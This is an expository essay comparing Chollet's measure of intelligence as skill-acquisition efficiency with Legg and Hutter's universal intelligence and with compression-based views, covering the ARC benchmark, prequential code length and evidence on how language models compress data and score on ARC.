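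Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid IS_0)}{H(S)}$$

Only knowledge relevant to the task counts toward P. Knowing French history doesn't increase a system's P for sorting unless it helps to write the sorting program.

Experience adds up the relevant new information in each round of training:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[H(S \mid IS_t) - H(S \mid IS_t, data_t)\right]$$

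IS_t is the system in round t, and data_t consists of the situation, the response and the feedback. Data that contain no new information for the system add nothing to E, however often they recur. But if the system fails to absorb some information, that information counts as new the next time it appears, so E can exceed 1.

Chollet combines these quantities as follows:

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\text{Avg}} \left[\omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_C \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

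The sum covers the curricula C after which the system reaches the threshold θ, each weighted by its probability. ω_T is the value the tester gives to task T. For a single task and curriculum, with ω_T = 1, the formula reduces to skill × GD / (P + E). A second version sets θ to the highest skill any program could reach.

### Three systems learn to sort

Suppose three systems all learn the 100-bit sorting program, with skill and value set to 1. System A already knows how to compare two numbers, which accounts for 20 bits, and gets the other 80 from training. Some of those 80 bits must come from a source other than the nearly sorted lists. For instance, the feedback could include a remark that later lists will be completely shuffled, which the shortest training solution would ignore. System B starts with the same knowledge but needs 180 bits of relevant information because it misses much of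 what it receives. System C starts with 95 of the 100 bits.

| System | GD | P | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| C | at most 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | at most 0.05 |

C can't do better however skilled it is, because at most 5 bits remain for it to work out. The hashtable also scores close to zero. If its training covers nearly every situation, the shortest program that fits the training is already a solution, and GD is almost zero.

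Good examples can also reduce a score to zero, which is a less welcome consequence. If a teacher includes a few thoroughly shuffled lists, the shortest program that fits them may well sort any list. GD is then 0, and so is the score of every learner, including one that discovers how to sort from three examples. Chollet accepts that fitting the past in the simplest way gets no credit, because he regards preparing for an uncertain future as a different achievement. But the formula also gives no credit for finding a short program that fits three examples, which can be very hard.

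### Why priors and experience add up to at least 1

The score of system A looks as if it could rise a great deal if A needed less experience. It can't, at least under some fairly natural assumptions. A system computes each new state from its previous state and the latest data, so the new state can't contain more information about S than those two did together. The new information in round t is therefore at least H(S | IS_t) − H(S | IS_{t+1}), ignoring small constants. When we add up all the rounds, the intermediate terms cancel. Adding the priors gives

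$$P + E \ge 1 - \frac{H(S \mid IS_n)}{H(S)}$$

where IS_n is the system at the end of training. If that final state determines S, the last term is about zero, and P + E can't fall much below 1.

The argument assumes that the system doesn't update itself at random, because a random change could find part of the solution by luck. It also assumes that the constants, one for each round, stay small compared with the length of S. The most doubtful assumption is that the final state determines the shortest solution. A system might write a 300-bit program that sorts by some other method and reveals little about the shortest, 100-bit one. If its final state leaves 30 of those 100 bits undetermined, P + E could be as low as 0.7.

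Where the assumptions hold, the score can't rise much above GD, so learner A already has nearly the highest score possible for its starting knowledge. For any learner that wastes nothing, P + E is about 1, and each bit it knows beforehand replaces one bit of experience. The denominator therefore measures waste, and priors lower the score only by reducing GD.

Chollet later described intelligence in similar terms, as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. According to Towell, Chollet believes people are already close to the bound. Towell uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that they can be close only for problems like those their ancestors faced. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on thousands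 of interacting parts. He doesn't need the theorem for this, because protein folding is a real problem that people were bad at. But AlphaFold's success is evidence of skill, and it doesn't establish that AlphaFold learned more efficiently than a person could have.

### Numbers that nobody can calculate

*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* rightly doubts that anyone could calculate GD, since this requires finding the shortest possible solution. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) adds that no program can even approximate H to within a fixed error. If one could, subtracting the error from its estimates would give a computable lower bound on H that grew without limit, which a theorem rules out. The upper bounds from practical compressors don't help much either, because P and E each involve a difference between two complexities, and upper bounds on both don't determine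 its size.

Gurevich's other objection is that GD depends on the choice of programming language. Chollet relies on the invariance theorem, which says that changing the language changes H by at most a constant. In Gurevich's example, the numerator of GD is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, so GD is 0.01. In a language that makes every complexity a million bits higher, the fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, and GD is almost 1.

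Nobody would choose such a language, but much smaller changes can reorder the three systems. Suppose a language adds only 100 bits to every complexity, including the conditional ones. The differences in P and E stay the same in bits, while the numerator of GD grows:

| System | Original score | Score with 100 bits added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.05 |

C, which started with nearly all the information it needed, now beats B, as it would with any addition of more than 30 bits. Scores can also exceed 1, because writing down even a solution the system already has takes 100 bits in this language. Constants like these matter for small puzzles because their solutions are short.

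Chollet's H also ignores running time, unlike Hernández-Orallo's measures of difficulty. By Chollet's measure, a beginner who knows the rules of chess therefore already has nearly the whole solution, because a program that tries every line of play is probably not much longer than the rules. Years of practice would add almost nothing to E. Chollet recognises that efficiency could also include computation, time, energy and risk, but his formula covers only information.

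Chollet offers the definition as a change of perspective and a basis for designing tests, not as the "one true" definition of intelligence. Gurevich, who notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, likewise thinks that algorithmic information theory works better here as inspiration than as a foundation. Testers can use the formula to identify what to control (what the system knew beforehand, how much it has seen, and how far the test departs from its training), but not to settle a close comparison between two real systems.

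### What counts as efficiency

The former student in Gurevich's dialogue asks whether "efficiency" means the human ability to grasp a concept from a few examples. Gurevich answers that this is one aspect, and that an efficient system can also adapt to moderate changes without extensive retraining, apply knowledge from earlier tasks to a new one, and use less computation. Chollet's formula, by contrast, leaves out computation and counts knowledge from earlier tasks as a prior when a new task begins. A system that transfers what it has learned may therefore score lower on the new task than one that starts from scratch.

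Chen cites evidence that children learn better than adults, and objects that if intelligence is learning efficiency, people become less intelligent as they grow up. The formula widens the gap between children and adults, because it also counts an adult's extra knowledge as priors. Chollet could accept much of this, since he equates intelligence with fluid intelligence. Chen also worries that machines would come out far ahead because they memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. This does not apply to the formula, which counts information rather than hours.

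Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. For example, one student might quickly master 90% of a subject and then slow down, while another starts slowly but learns the rest faster. In Chollet's formula, which student counts as more intelligent depends on the skill threshold θ, and there is no mathematical basis for choosing it. The quick starter would probably score higher at θ = 0.9, and the slow starter might score higher at θ = 0.99.

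Gurevich doubts that intelligence reduces entirely to efficient learning, though he considers such learning a manifestation of it. When he asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, about the definition, Valiant replied that Chollet does have a model, but asked "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" Fluid intelligence is the obvious candidate, but psychologists identified it through correlations between people's test results, and Chollet's formula doesn't predict such correlations.

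### The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Its tasks consist of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. Each task has about three demonstration pairs of input and output grids that follow the same rule. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to continue a line until it hits an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to produce the whole output grid, including its size. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test grid, and an attempt fails if even one cell is wrong.

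In the formalism, each task's demonstrations are its curriculum, and the skill program is a program that applies the task's rule to new grids. Three demonstrations leave little room for a system to gain skill through large amounts of data from the task itself. Chollet created 1,000 tasks, 400 for training and 600 for evaluation. He kept 200 of the evaluation tasks private so that developers could not prepare their systems for them.

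To make comparisons with people fair, Chollet listed the prior knowledge that the tasks assume. He based the list on Core Knowledge, a theory by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues about what people are born with or learn very early:

| Prior | Examples |
|---|---|
| Objects | Cells can form an object, which persists and can affect others on contact |
| Goals | Some objects behave as if they were trying to reach something |
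| Numbers | Counting and comparing small quantities |
| Geometry | Lines, symmetry, rotation, containment, making shapes larger or smaller |

The tasks need no language or facts about the world, but *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* objects that the grids favour people because a two-dimensional layout suits human eyes. A plain list, it argues, would be a more natural form for a general test of finding short programs. Chollet could reply that he meant to test human-like intelligence, but a machine without vision would still have to acquire knowledge that people already have.

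ARC resembles the C-test in that both require finding a rule from a few examples. But a program generated the C-test's items, while Chollet wrote his by hand. He worried that developers could reverse-engineer a generating program, or that a learning system could pick up its regularities from a large enough sample, so that the items would be new only in appearance. Writing tasks by hand avoids a fixed generator, but the collection is small, and ARC has no computed measure of difficulty like the C-test's.

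ARC also doesn't measure GD, P or E. Its score is the share of tasks solved, and Chollet lists its failure to quantify generalization as a weakness. A developer can still build in many functions for rotating, colouring and copying shapes, then search through combinations of them. The formula would count much of this as priors, but the ARC score doesn't adjust for it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tying the definition to one class of abstraction puzzles could end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. The definition avoids this in principle because its scope can include any tasks, but nobody can calculate the formula, so people judge systems by the benchmark. Chollet has been fairly modest about what the benchmark's original version can establish. In a 2025 remark quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he calls it "the simplest,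 most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible" and says that a system that fails it has almost no ability to adapt to unfamiliar situations.

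## After 2019: where the two definitions agree and where they conflict

Chollet knew of three earlier definitions of intelligence based on algorithmic information theory: the C-test, AIXI and universal intelligence. He says only, in one short paragraph, that his approach "represents a very different perspective" and that readers who know the others will see this immediately. His argument against compression comes a few pages earlier, where he explains why generalization is difficult. He writes that preparing for an uncertain future has a cost that is "antagonistic to policy compression".

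### Compressing behaviour and compressing observations

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The shortest policy that would have worked perfectly in the past leaves out everything that wasn't needed then, some of which may be useful later. Chollet imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible. This child would not be well educated and would cope badly with new situations. He thinks this is why children play games and pick up knowledge unrelated to their current decisions.

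Chollet also gives a numerical example in which a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is x > 0, but it misclassifies a third point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A nearest-neighbour program stores the first two points and gives any new point the label of the closer one. Since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one, this program classifies it correctly. The program is longer than the rule, but Chollet considers it better prepared for the future.

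The example is less convincing than it looks. With two stored points, the nearest-neighbour program switches from false to true halfway between them, at −0.3. The rule x > −0.3 gives the same answers without storing either point, and it is only a few characters longer than x > 0. The two rules disagree only between −0.3 and 0, which is where Chollet put his third point. If he had labelled that point "false", x > 0 would have been right and the nearest-neighbour program wrong.

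Which rule is better depends on where cut-offs tend to be. If every cut-off between −0.75 and 0.15 were equally likely, the short rule, x > 0, would mislabel about 36% of new points spread evenly over that range, and the nearest-neighbour program would mislabel 25%. But if the label records whether a bank account is in credit, the cut-off is zero and the short rule is always right. The learner can't find out which of these situations it is in by storing the data.

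Legg and Hutter have a reply to the candy example, because they apply Occam's razor to models of the environment and not to policies. In their environment that always gives the maximum reward, the shortest optimal policy is to do nothing, however rich the environment is. A short description of what the agent observes would still have to capture that richness. If, after 1,000 cycles, the reward starts to depend on what the agent does, an agent that kept only its policy has to start from scratch, while one that compressed its observations already knows a good deal about what its actions lead to. Lossless compression also discards nothing, so a compressed record of everything the child saw in ten years would contain a lot about people, language and streets, even if none of it ever led to candy.

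This reply doesn't work for the points on the line, where x > 0 is both the learner's policy and its model of where the labels come from. But Solomonoff induction doesn't commit to the shortest rule. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Marcus Hutter describes it as combining Occam's razor with a principle he attributes to Epicurus: if several hypotheses describe the data equally well, "don't discard any of them".

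Suppose a learner gives x > 0 a weight of 3/4 and spreads the other 1/4 evenly over all the cut-offs between the two original points. At −0.1 it gives "true" a probability of about 0.18. When the label turns out to be true, the learner needs about 2.5 bits to encode it, and it drops x > 0 and every other rule that the third point contradicts. A learner that had put all its weight on x > 0 would have given "true" a probability of zero, so its code length would be infinite. Earlier in the same interview, Hutter introduces Solomonoff induction more simply, as finding the shortest program that reproduces the data and letting it keep running. Chollet's objection does apply to that simplified version.

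Part of the objection also applies to the mixture. It still assigns "false" the higher probability for −0.1, so its single best answer is wrong. It corrects this only after receiving the right label, which Chollet's evaluation phase does not provide. Solomonoff's guarantee limits the total error of a learner that sees the correct outcome after every prediction, but it implies little about a learner that has to stop learning before the test.

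Real systems also have limited memory, unlike Solomonoff induction, which needs the whole history and infinitely many programs. An office-cleaning robot might store only its fastest route, or also a map that includes rooms it never has to enter. The map is useless until something blocks a corridor. The robot has to decide what to keep before it knows what will happen, and if it keeps only what its past work required, it will be badly prepared. Chollet's argument is strongest here. But compressing the map well also helps the robot prepare, because it can then store more of the building in the same memory.

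Chollet concludes that intelligence "is not curve-fitting". This follows from how he defines generalization difficulty, but we can't infer from it how often the simplest program that fits the known data is good enough in practice.

### Code length as the area under a learning curve

The two approaches come closest when a compressor starts out knowing little and has to learn from the data it is compressing. Its sequential code length adds up what it pays for each item before training on it:

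$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\left(\log_2 p_1 + \log_2 p_2 + \dots + \log_2 p_N\right)$$

Here p₁ is the probability that the learner gave to the first item, p₂ the probability that it gave to the second after training on the first, and so on up to the last item, N. This sum can be plotted as a learning curve, with the number of items seen so far on the horizontal axis and the bits needed to encode the next item on the vertical axis. The curve falls as the learner improves. Each item adds a bar one item wide and −log₂ p bits high, so the area under the curve is the total code length. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) describes the code length in the same way. The method is usually called prequential coding, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces it to work by Dawid in 1984.

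Suppose two learners each compress a sequence of 1,000 symbols. The quick learner uses 8 bits for each of the first 100 symbols and 1 bit for each symbol after that, for a total of 1,700 bits. The slow learner uses 8 bits for each of the first 500 and 1 bit for each of the rest, for a total of 4,500. Both predict equally well by the end, so they would score the same on a test of final skill, even though their code lengths differ. A model already trained on similar data uses 1 bit per symbol from the start, for a total of 1,000 bits, plus the size of the model if one counts it, as the Hutter Prize does.

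The code length becomes less sensitive to learning speed as the data get longer. Over a million symbols, the quick learner needs 1,000,700 bits and the slow one 1,003,500, a difference of less than 0.3%. A third learner that never improves and always needs 2 bits per symbol would beat the quick learner on any sequence shorter than 700 symbols and lose on any longer one. So code length mostly rewards a fast start on short tasks, as Chollet would want, but comes close to measuring final skill on very long ones. Choosing the length of the data has much the same influence on the result as choosing the skill threshold in Chollet's formula.

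Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed that sequential coding makes a large practical difference for neural networks. In their example, Alice and Bob both have a set of images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob. If she trains a network and sends it to him, her message has to include the network's parameters. With sequential coding, she sends the first few labels without using a model, and she and Bob then train identical networks as more labels arrive, so she never has to send the parameters.

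| How Alice sends the labels | 60,000 handwritten digits (kilobits) | 50,000 small photographs (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 199 | 166 |
| With a network, at 32 bits per parameter | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| With a network that others have compressed | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| With sequential coding | 4.1 | 45.3 |

With sequential coding, Alice needed about 0.07 bits per label for the digits, compared with 3.3 bits without a model. The networks also correctly classified 99.5% of unseen digits and 93.3% of unseen photographs. The sequential results show that the networks had found a great deal of structure in the data, even though they appear to compress very poorly when Alice sends their parameters.

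Blier and Ollivier also consider randomly assigned labels, which a network can memorise to get every training example right. When they measured the code length with a different method that counts the information in the parameters, the code was no shorter than one based on guessing. Memorisation doesn't shorten a sequential code either, because each label is encoded before the learner has had a chance to memorise it.

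As with the Hutter Prize, the totals hardly reflect the design work. Alice and Bob agree on the network and training method in advance, and Blier and Ollivier reported the designs that compressed best. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* accordingly describes sequential code length as the information content of a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

### What the extra area measures

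If even the fully trained learner needs 1 bit per symbol, that part of the area under the curve is unavoidable. The rest is the extra bits used while the learner is still learning, which in the example come to 700 for the quick learner and 3,500 for the slow one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this extra area to estimate the description length of the final model. The reasoning is that the message lets the receiver reconstruct both the data and the model, so subtracting the description length of the data given the model from the length of the message should leave the description length of the model.

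The estimate can't be exact. If the quick and the slow learner arrive at the same final model, the shortest description of that model can't be both 700 and 3,500 bits long, so at least the larger figure must include extra bits from the slow learner's failure to absorb what it saw. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same estimate because developers can calculate it from the records of an ordinary training run, but calls the method crude and not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a more careful version, in which the extra code length is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, if that description length is measured against the range of parameters the training algorithm tends to produce.

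The extra area is a poor estimate of a model's size, but for the same reason it is a fairly good counterpart to experience in Chollet's formula. In his example, a fast learner needs only the first ten steps of a curriculum, while a slow one needs all 100, and the formula counts only the steps each learner needs as experience. Similarly, once a learner's curve has reached its final loss, further data add nothing to the extra area.

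The two quantities still differ, because Chollet counts the information about the solution that a system could have extracted at each step, while the extra area measures how badly the system predicted. A learner could predict badly at a step that contained no useful information. But researchers can measure sequential code length, unlike anything in Chollet's formula.

The connection is especially convenient for language models, because a developer who trains one in a single pass over its data already has the learning curve. The loss on each batch, measured before the model trains on it, gives that batch's code length. In February 2023 Jack Rae, then a team lead at OpenAI, gave a talk called "Compression for AGI". According to Fu's (2023) announcement in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Rae would present large language models as state-of-the-art lossless compressors. He saw them as early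 support for a hypothesis more than 70 years old, that statistical models which compress their data better also learn more general capabilities from it.

Chollet could accept all of this and still ask for a different measurement. The learning curve for a collection of web pages shows how quickly the model learned from web pages. To measure how quickly it learns an unfamiliar game, a tester has to start a new curve at the game's first move. If the tester then averages over many unfamiliar tasks, sequential code length comes quite close to what Chollet wants, except that it doesn't penalize the model for what it already knew.

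### Does efficiency belong in the definition?

Legg and Hutter reviewed several definitions that mention limited resources, and they consider the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, they apply to every agent and a definition doesn't need to mention them. If the limits are avoidable, somebody might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human for having a smaller brain.

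The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but Chollet's formula divides by information and leaves out both brain size and computation. Adjusting for experience fits our intuitions better. If two beginners reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, most people would consider the first more gifted.

Legg and Hutter's measure usually agrees with this judgment, because slow learners miss reward. They write that one could call a fast learner "data efficient". Suppose an environment lasts 1,000 rounds and gives an agent 1/1,000 of a point for each round after it works out the rule. An agent that needs 100 rounds to work it out earns 0.9 points, and one that needs 500 earns 0.5. If the same total reward is spread over a million rounds, they earn 0.9999 and 0.9995. As with code length, learning speed matters much less when the task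 is long.

Hutter's definition of intelligence doesn't list most mental abilities. In the Lex Fridman Podcast he says that creativity, memorisation, planning and knowledge are "emergent phenomena" of the definition, because an agent needs them to perform well in a wide range of environments. The same is true of fast learning. Chollet instead defines intelligence as fast learning and treats good performance as its result.

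The definitions of two other AI researchers, Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel, differ on whether intelligence requires limited resources. In the version that Legg and Hutter quote, Wang defines intelligence as an agent's ability to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Taken literally, this excludes AIXI, which has unlimited resources. Legg and Hutter think that three other resource-based definitions may be merely superfluous, but they don't include Wang's, so presumably his is the one they consider wrong. Goertzel's definition, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", doesn't mention resources and is much closer to theirs.

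Wang and Chollet both think of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge. But Wang treats scarcity as a condition an agent must work under, while Chollet's measure divides by the amount of information the agent uses. Under Wang's definition, using less information than it has doesn't by itself make an agent more intelligent.

### The same three learners under both definitions

We can now score the quick learner, the slow learner and the pretrained model under each approach. Suppose the pretrained model stores a million bits of knowledge, including all 700 bits that this task requires, while the other two start with no relevant knowledge. We measure reward in the environment with 1,000 rounds. For Chollet's score, we set skill and value to 1, use the extra area as a rough substitute for experience, and set the task's generalization difficulty to 0.4 for the two learners.

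| Learner | Code length | Code length plus stored knowledge | Reward | Chollet's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1,700 | 1,700 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Slow | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Pretrained | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 1.0 | 0 |

The quick learner beats the slow one in every column. The pretrained model comes first on code length and reward, and last in the other two columns. So the approaches agree about learners that start with the same knowledge, and nearly all the disagreement in this example comes from how they treat prior knowledge.

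Chollet's formula also differs from counting a model's size, because it barely counts irrelevant knowledge as a prior. Suppose the pretrained model's million bits are all about French history and it learns this task exactly as the quick learner does. Its code length, including stored knowledge, is then 1,001,700 bits, still by far the worst, but Chollet's formula gives it almost the same score as the quick learner. His definition therefore penalizes large general models less than the Hutter Prize does, as long as the test is unfamiliar to them.

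### The conflicts that remain

The main points of comparison between the two definitions are as follows:

| | Universal intelligence | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All computable environments with a limited total reward | Tasks that people choose |
| Weight of a task | Halves with each bit of the environment's description | The value people place on it |
| Relevant prior knowledge | Free | Lowers the score |
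| Slow learning | Costs the reward missed in the meantime | Counts as more experience |
| Mistakes during learning | Can cost reward | Free |
| Computation | Free | Free |
| What the tester scores | Everything from the first action on | A frozen program after training |

Chollet defines a system's own scope as the valued tasks it can learn well enough, so averaging each system's scores over its own scope can favor a narrow system over a broad one. Suppose one system can learn only 2 tasks out of 100, with a score of 0.4 on each, while another can learn all 100 with a score of 0.3. Averaged over their own scopes, the narrow system scores higher. Averaged over all 100 tasks, it scores 0.008 and the broad one still scores 0.3. Chollet therefore wants comparisons to start from a shared scope. Universal intelligence avoids the problem because every agent is scored on every environment.

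Both definitions leave the weights partly to human choice, but a tester's chosen values are easier for others to see and object to than a choice of reference machine.

Hutter's best reason for favouring simple environments is that the universe appears to be simple. In the Lex Fridman Podcast he says that a few physical theories describe virtually everything. But he also says that Earth can't be compressed into a couple of equations, and compares it to a library. A short program can generate every possible 500-page book, so the complete library contains almost no information. An ordinary library holds a small part of that collection but contains a lot of information, because somebody had to select the books. Agents live in a small part of the universe, so their tasks can be complicated even if the laws of physics are short. This weakens the case for Legg and Hutter's weights as a guide to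 the problems an agent is likely to meet, and gives Chollet some reason to choose tasks by hand.

Both definitions cover acting as well as predicting. In Chollet's formalism, a response can change the state of the task and therefore the situations that follow. The definitions differ in how they treat mistakes made while learning. Suppose two machines learn to drive equally well from the same amount of information, but one crashes five times while learning. If crashing loses reward, the other machine has the higher universal intelligence, while Chollet's formula gives both the same score. Chollet does note that seeking out new situations can make learning both faster and more dangerous.

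Code length measures none of this, because a predictor doesn't affect what it predicts. Hutter's examples of pure prediction are weather forecasts, the stock market and the number sequences in IQ tests. He tells Fridman that he sees no difference "between compression, understanding and prediction", but he says this about making sense of data that a scientist already has, not about designing the experiment that produces the data.

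Hutter also makes fairly modest claims for compression as a measure of progress. Researchers who build language models often rank them by perplexity, which is a form of code length. He says that perplexity correlates strongly with how well the models do their tasks, and that it is imperfect but good enough as an intermediate aim. Around the time of the interview, he had just announced a tenfold increase in the Hutter Prize, which had started at 50,000 euros. Later that year, Fridman also discussed the prize with Chollet in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*. In his paper, Chollet lists it among the competitions meant to speed up progress. He warns that such contests often lead entrants to optimise the one thing measured and take shortcuts with everything else.

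## 2020 to 2024: large language models judged by each definition

Developers train language models to minimise code length, and from 2020 onwards they did this with much larger networks and much more text. People who see this as a route to general intelligence usually rely on some version of the following argument:

1. Training reduces the number of bits that a language model needs to encode text.
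2. Once a model has exploited the easy patterns, it can save more bits only by learning about the world that the text describes.
3. A system that has learned enough about the world is generally intelligent, or would be with a few additions.

Training a model to minimize log-loss is mathematically equivalent to minimizing code length, if we don't count the model's parameters. The claim that saving bits takes knowledge of the world is empirical. Whether that knowledge amounts to intelligence is mostly a matter of definition. Legg and Hutter would want the system to use its knowledge to earn reward in many environments, while Chollet would ask how efficiently it learns something new.

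A lower loss doesn't by itself show what a language model has learned. Suppose a web page includes the statement that the square root of 1,764 is 42. A model that can't do the calculation and gives 42 a probability of 1% needs 6.6 bits to encode the answer, while one that can and gives 42 a probability of 99% needs 0.014 bits. Learning to calculate saves over six bits here, but a model could save far more by getting slightly better at predicting commas across the whole web.

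### Sutskever's argument from shared structure

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a careful case for the empirical premise in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* covered the talk, and the forum post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* contains a transcript. Sutskever wanted to explain why a network that only learns to predict unlabelled data gets better at other tasks. For labelled data, a short proof shows that a network will do well on new examples of the same kind if it makes few errors in training and has fewer adjustable parameters than training examples. He knew of no satisfying equivalent for unlabelled data.

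Suppose X is a large file of film reviews, and Y is a small file of reviews that people have marked as good or bad. Compressed separately, X takes up 5,000,000 bits and Y takes up 900. If a compressor needs only 5,000,600 bits for the two files joined together, it has saved 300 bits by using structure that they share. For instance, it may have used the fact that "tedious" and "dull" tend to occur in the same reviews in X. Sutskever argues that a better compressor will find more of this shared structure, so X will help it more with Y.

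He calls the possible improvement that a learner has missed its regret. Let K(Y | X) be the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can consult X. For any compressor C that can also consult X,

$$K(Y \mid X) \le |C(Y \mid X)| + \ell(C) + c$$

where |C(Y | X)| is the number of bits C needs for Y, ℓ(C) is the length of C's own program, and c is a constant. The inequality holds because a program can always include C and run it. An ideal compressor that found the shortest program would therefore have almost no regret. X might be random and useless, but then nobody else could have got any help from it either.

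In practice, developers train a network on a mixture of data instead of letting it consult one entire file while it encodes another. Sutskever says that compressing the two files joined together works just as well. He leaves out the proof, which relies on K(X, Y) being equal to K(X) + K(Y | X) up to a logarithmic term.

Nobody can build the ideal compressor, so Sutskever suggests that large neural networks approximate it. A network can run small programs, and training searches among them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. A bigger network can represent more programs, so it should come closer to the ideal. This is an analogy, not a theorem. The inequality limits how far any compressor can beat the ideal one, but not how far a trained network can fall short of it. Sutskever admits that his account explains neural networks only "if you squint hard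 enough". According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, someone at the talk pointed out that the order of the data matters in training but not in Kolmogorov's theory.

Sutskever's evidence came from image GPT, a network that OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict pictures one pixel at a time. He chose pictures because language models can be explained more simply, since a document that repeats a pattern will probably continue it. The researchers trained a very simple classifier on the network's internal activity to recognise what the pictures showed. On a standard set of small photographs, the classifier got better as the pixel predictions improved. On a harder set, it came close to the best methods of the time without matching them. The network had evidently learned something about objects by predicting pixels, without labels. Sutskever did not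 argue in the talk that this leads to general intelligence, so the last step of the scaling argument needs separate support even if he is right.

### A text model compresses photographs and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested something similar with language models that had trained mainly on text. They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale patches of photographs, and speech from audiobooks. The language models compressed the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes without changing their parameters, so anything that a model learned about a particular photograph had to come from the piece in front of it. The ordinary compressors below worked on the whole file. LZMA2 is a general file compressor, while PNG and FLAC are formats for images and audio. The figures show the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

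| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Small network, counting parameters | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting parameters | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech, but Chinchilla comes first on either set of figures if its parameters are not counted in the compressed size. The small network, which has 3.2 million parameters, compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech. Chinchilla was trained on web text, code and books, and Delétang and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that this data included pictures or sound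 encoded as text. Chinchilla had therefore learned something from text that also helped it compress quite different data. The models also generally compressed each piece of data better as they processed more of it.

This is good evidence that a network with fixed parameters can adapt to new data. It's weaker evidence that the network can work out an unfamiliar rule, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a predictor can save a lot of bits from this similarity alone. LZMA2, which has no stored knowledge of photographs, reduced them to 57.9% of their original size.

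Counting the parameters changes the ranking. The small network does best on Wikipedia, partly because it was trained on the first tenth of the same file, and LZMA2 does best on photographs and speech. Delétang and colleagues estimate that a large language model would need at least terabytes of data to reach a worthwhile compression rate this way. In experiments with smaller networks, they found a best model size for each amount of data, beyond which extra parameters took up more space than they saved. The scaling argument therefore works only if one ignores the size of the parameters or spreads it over a huge amount of data.

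*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* tests whether better compressors are more capable. The researchers took 31 public language models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured how many bits per character the models needed for recent web pages, code and mathematics papers. Models that needed fewer bits had higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.93, and a straight line typically predicted a model's average to within about 3 percentage points. The relationship was much weaker when the text didn't match the subject, such as when general-knowledge scores were compared with the compression of code. The researchers excluded three models from the mathematics results because these seemed to have trained on the benchmark questions. "Intelligence" here means the average benchmark score, which the researchers justify by citing the idea of achieving goals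 in a wide range of environments. But a dozen benchmarks cover only a small part of what Legg and Hutter had in mind, and the study doesn't adjust for the amount of training data. In Chollet's terms, it connects one skill, predicting text, with several others. This supports the claim that compression brings useful knowledge, but doesn't show that such knowledge amounts to intelligence.

### Early language models on ARC

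Language models did much worse on Chollet's benchmark. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) gives these scores for models that received the puzzles as text and answered directly. The semi-private set contains 100 tasks that the organisers never published but showed to commercial models during testing.

| Model | Semi-private tasks solved | Public evaluation tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
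| GPT-3 | not given | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |

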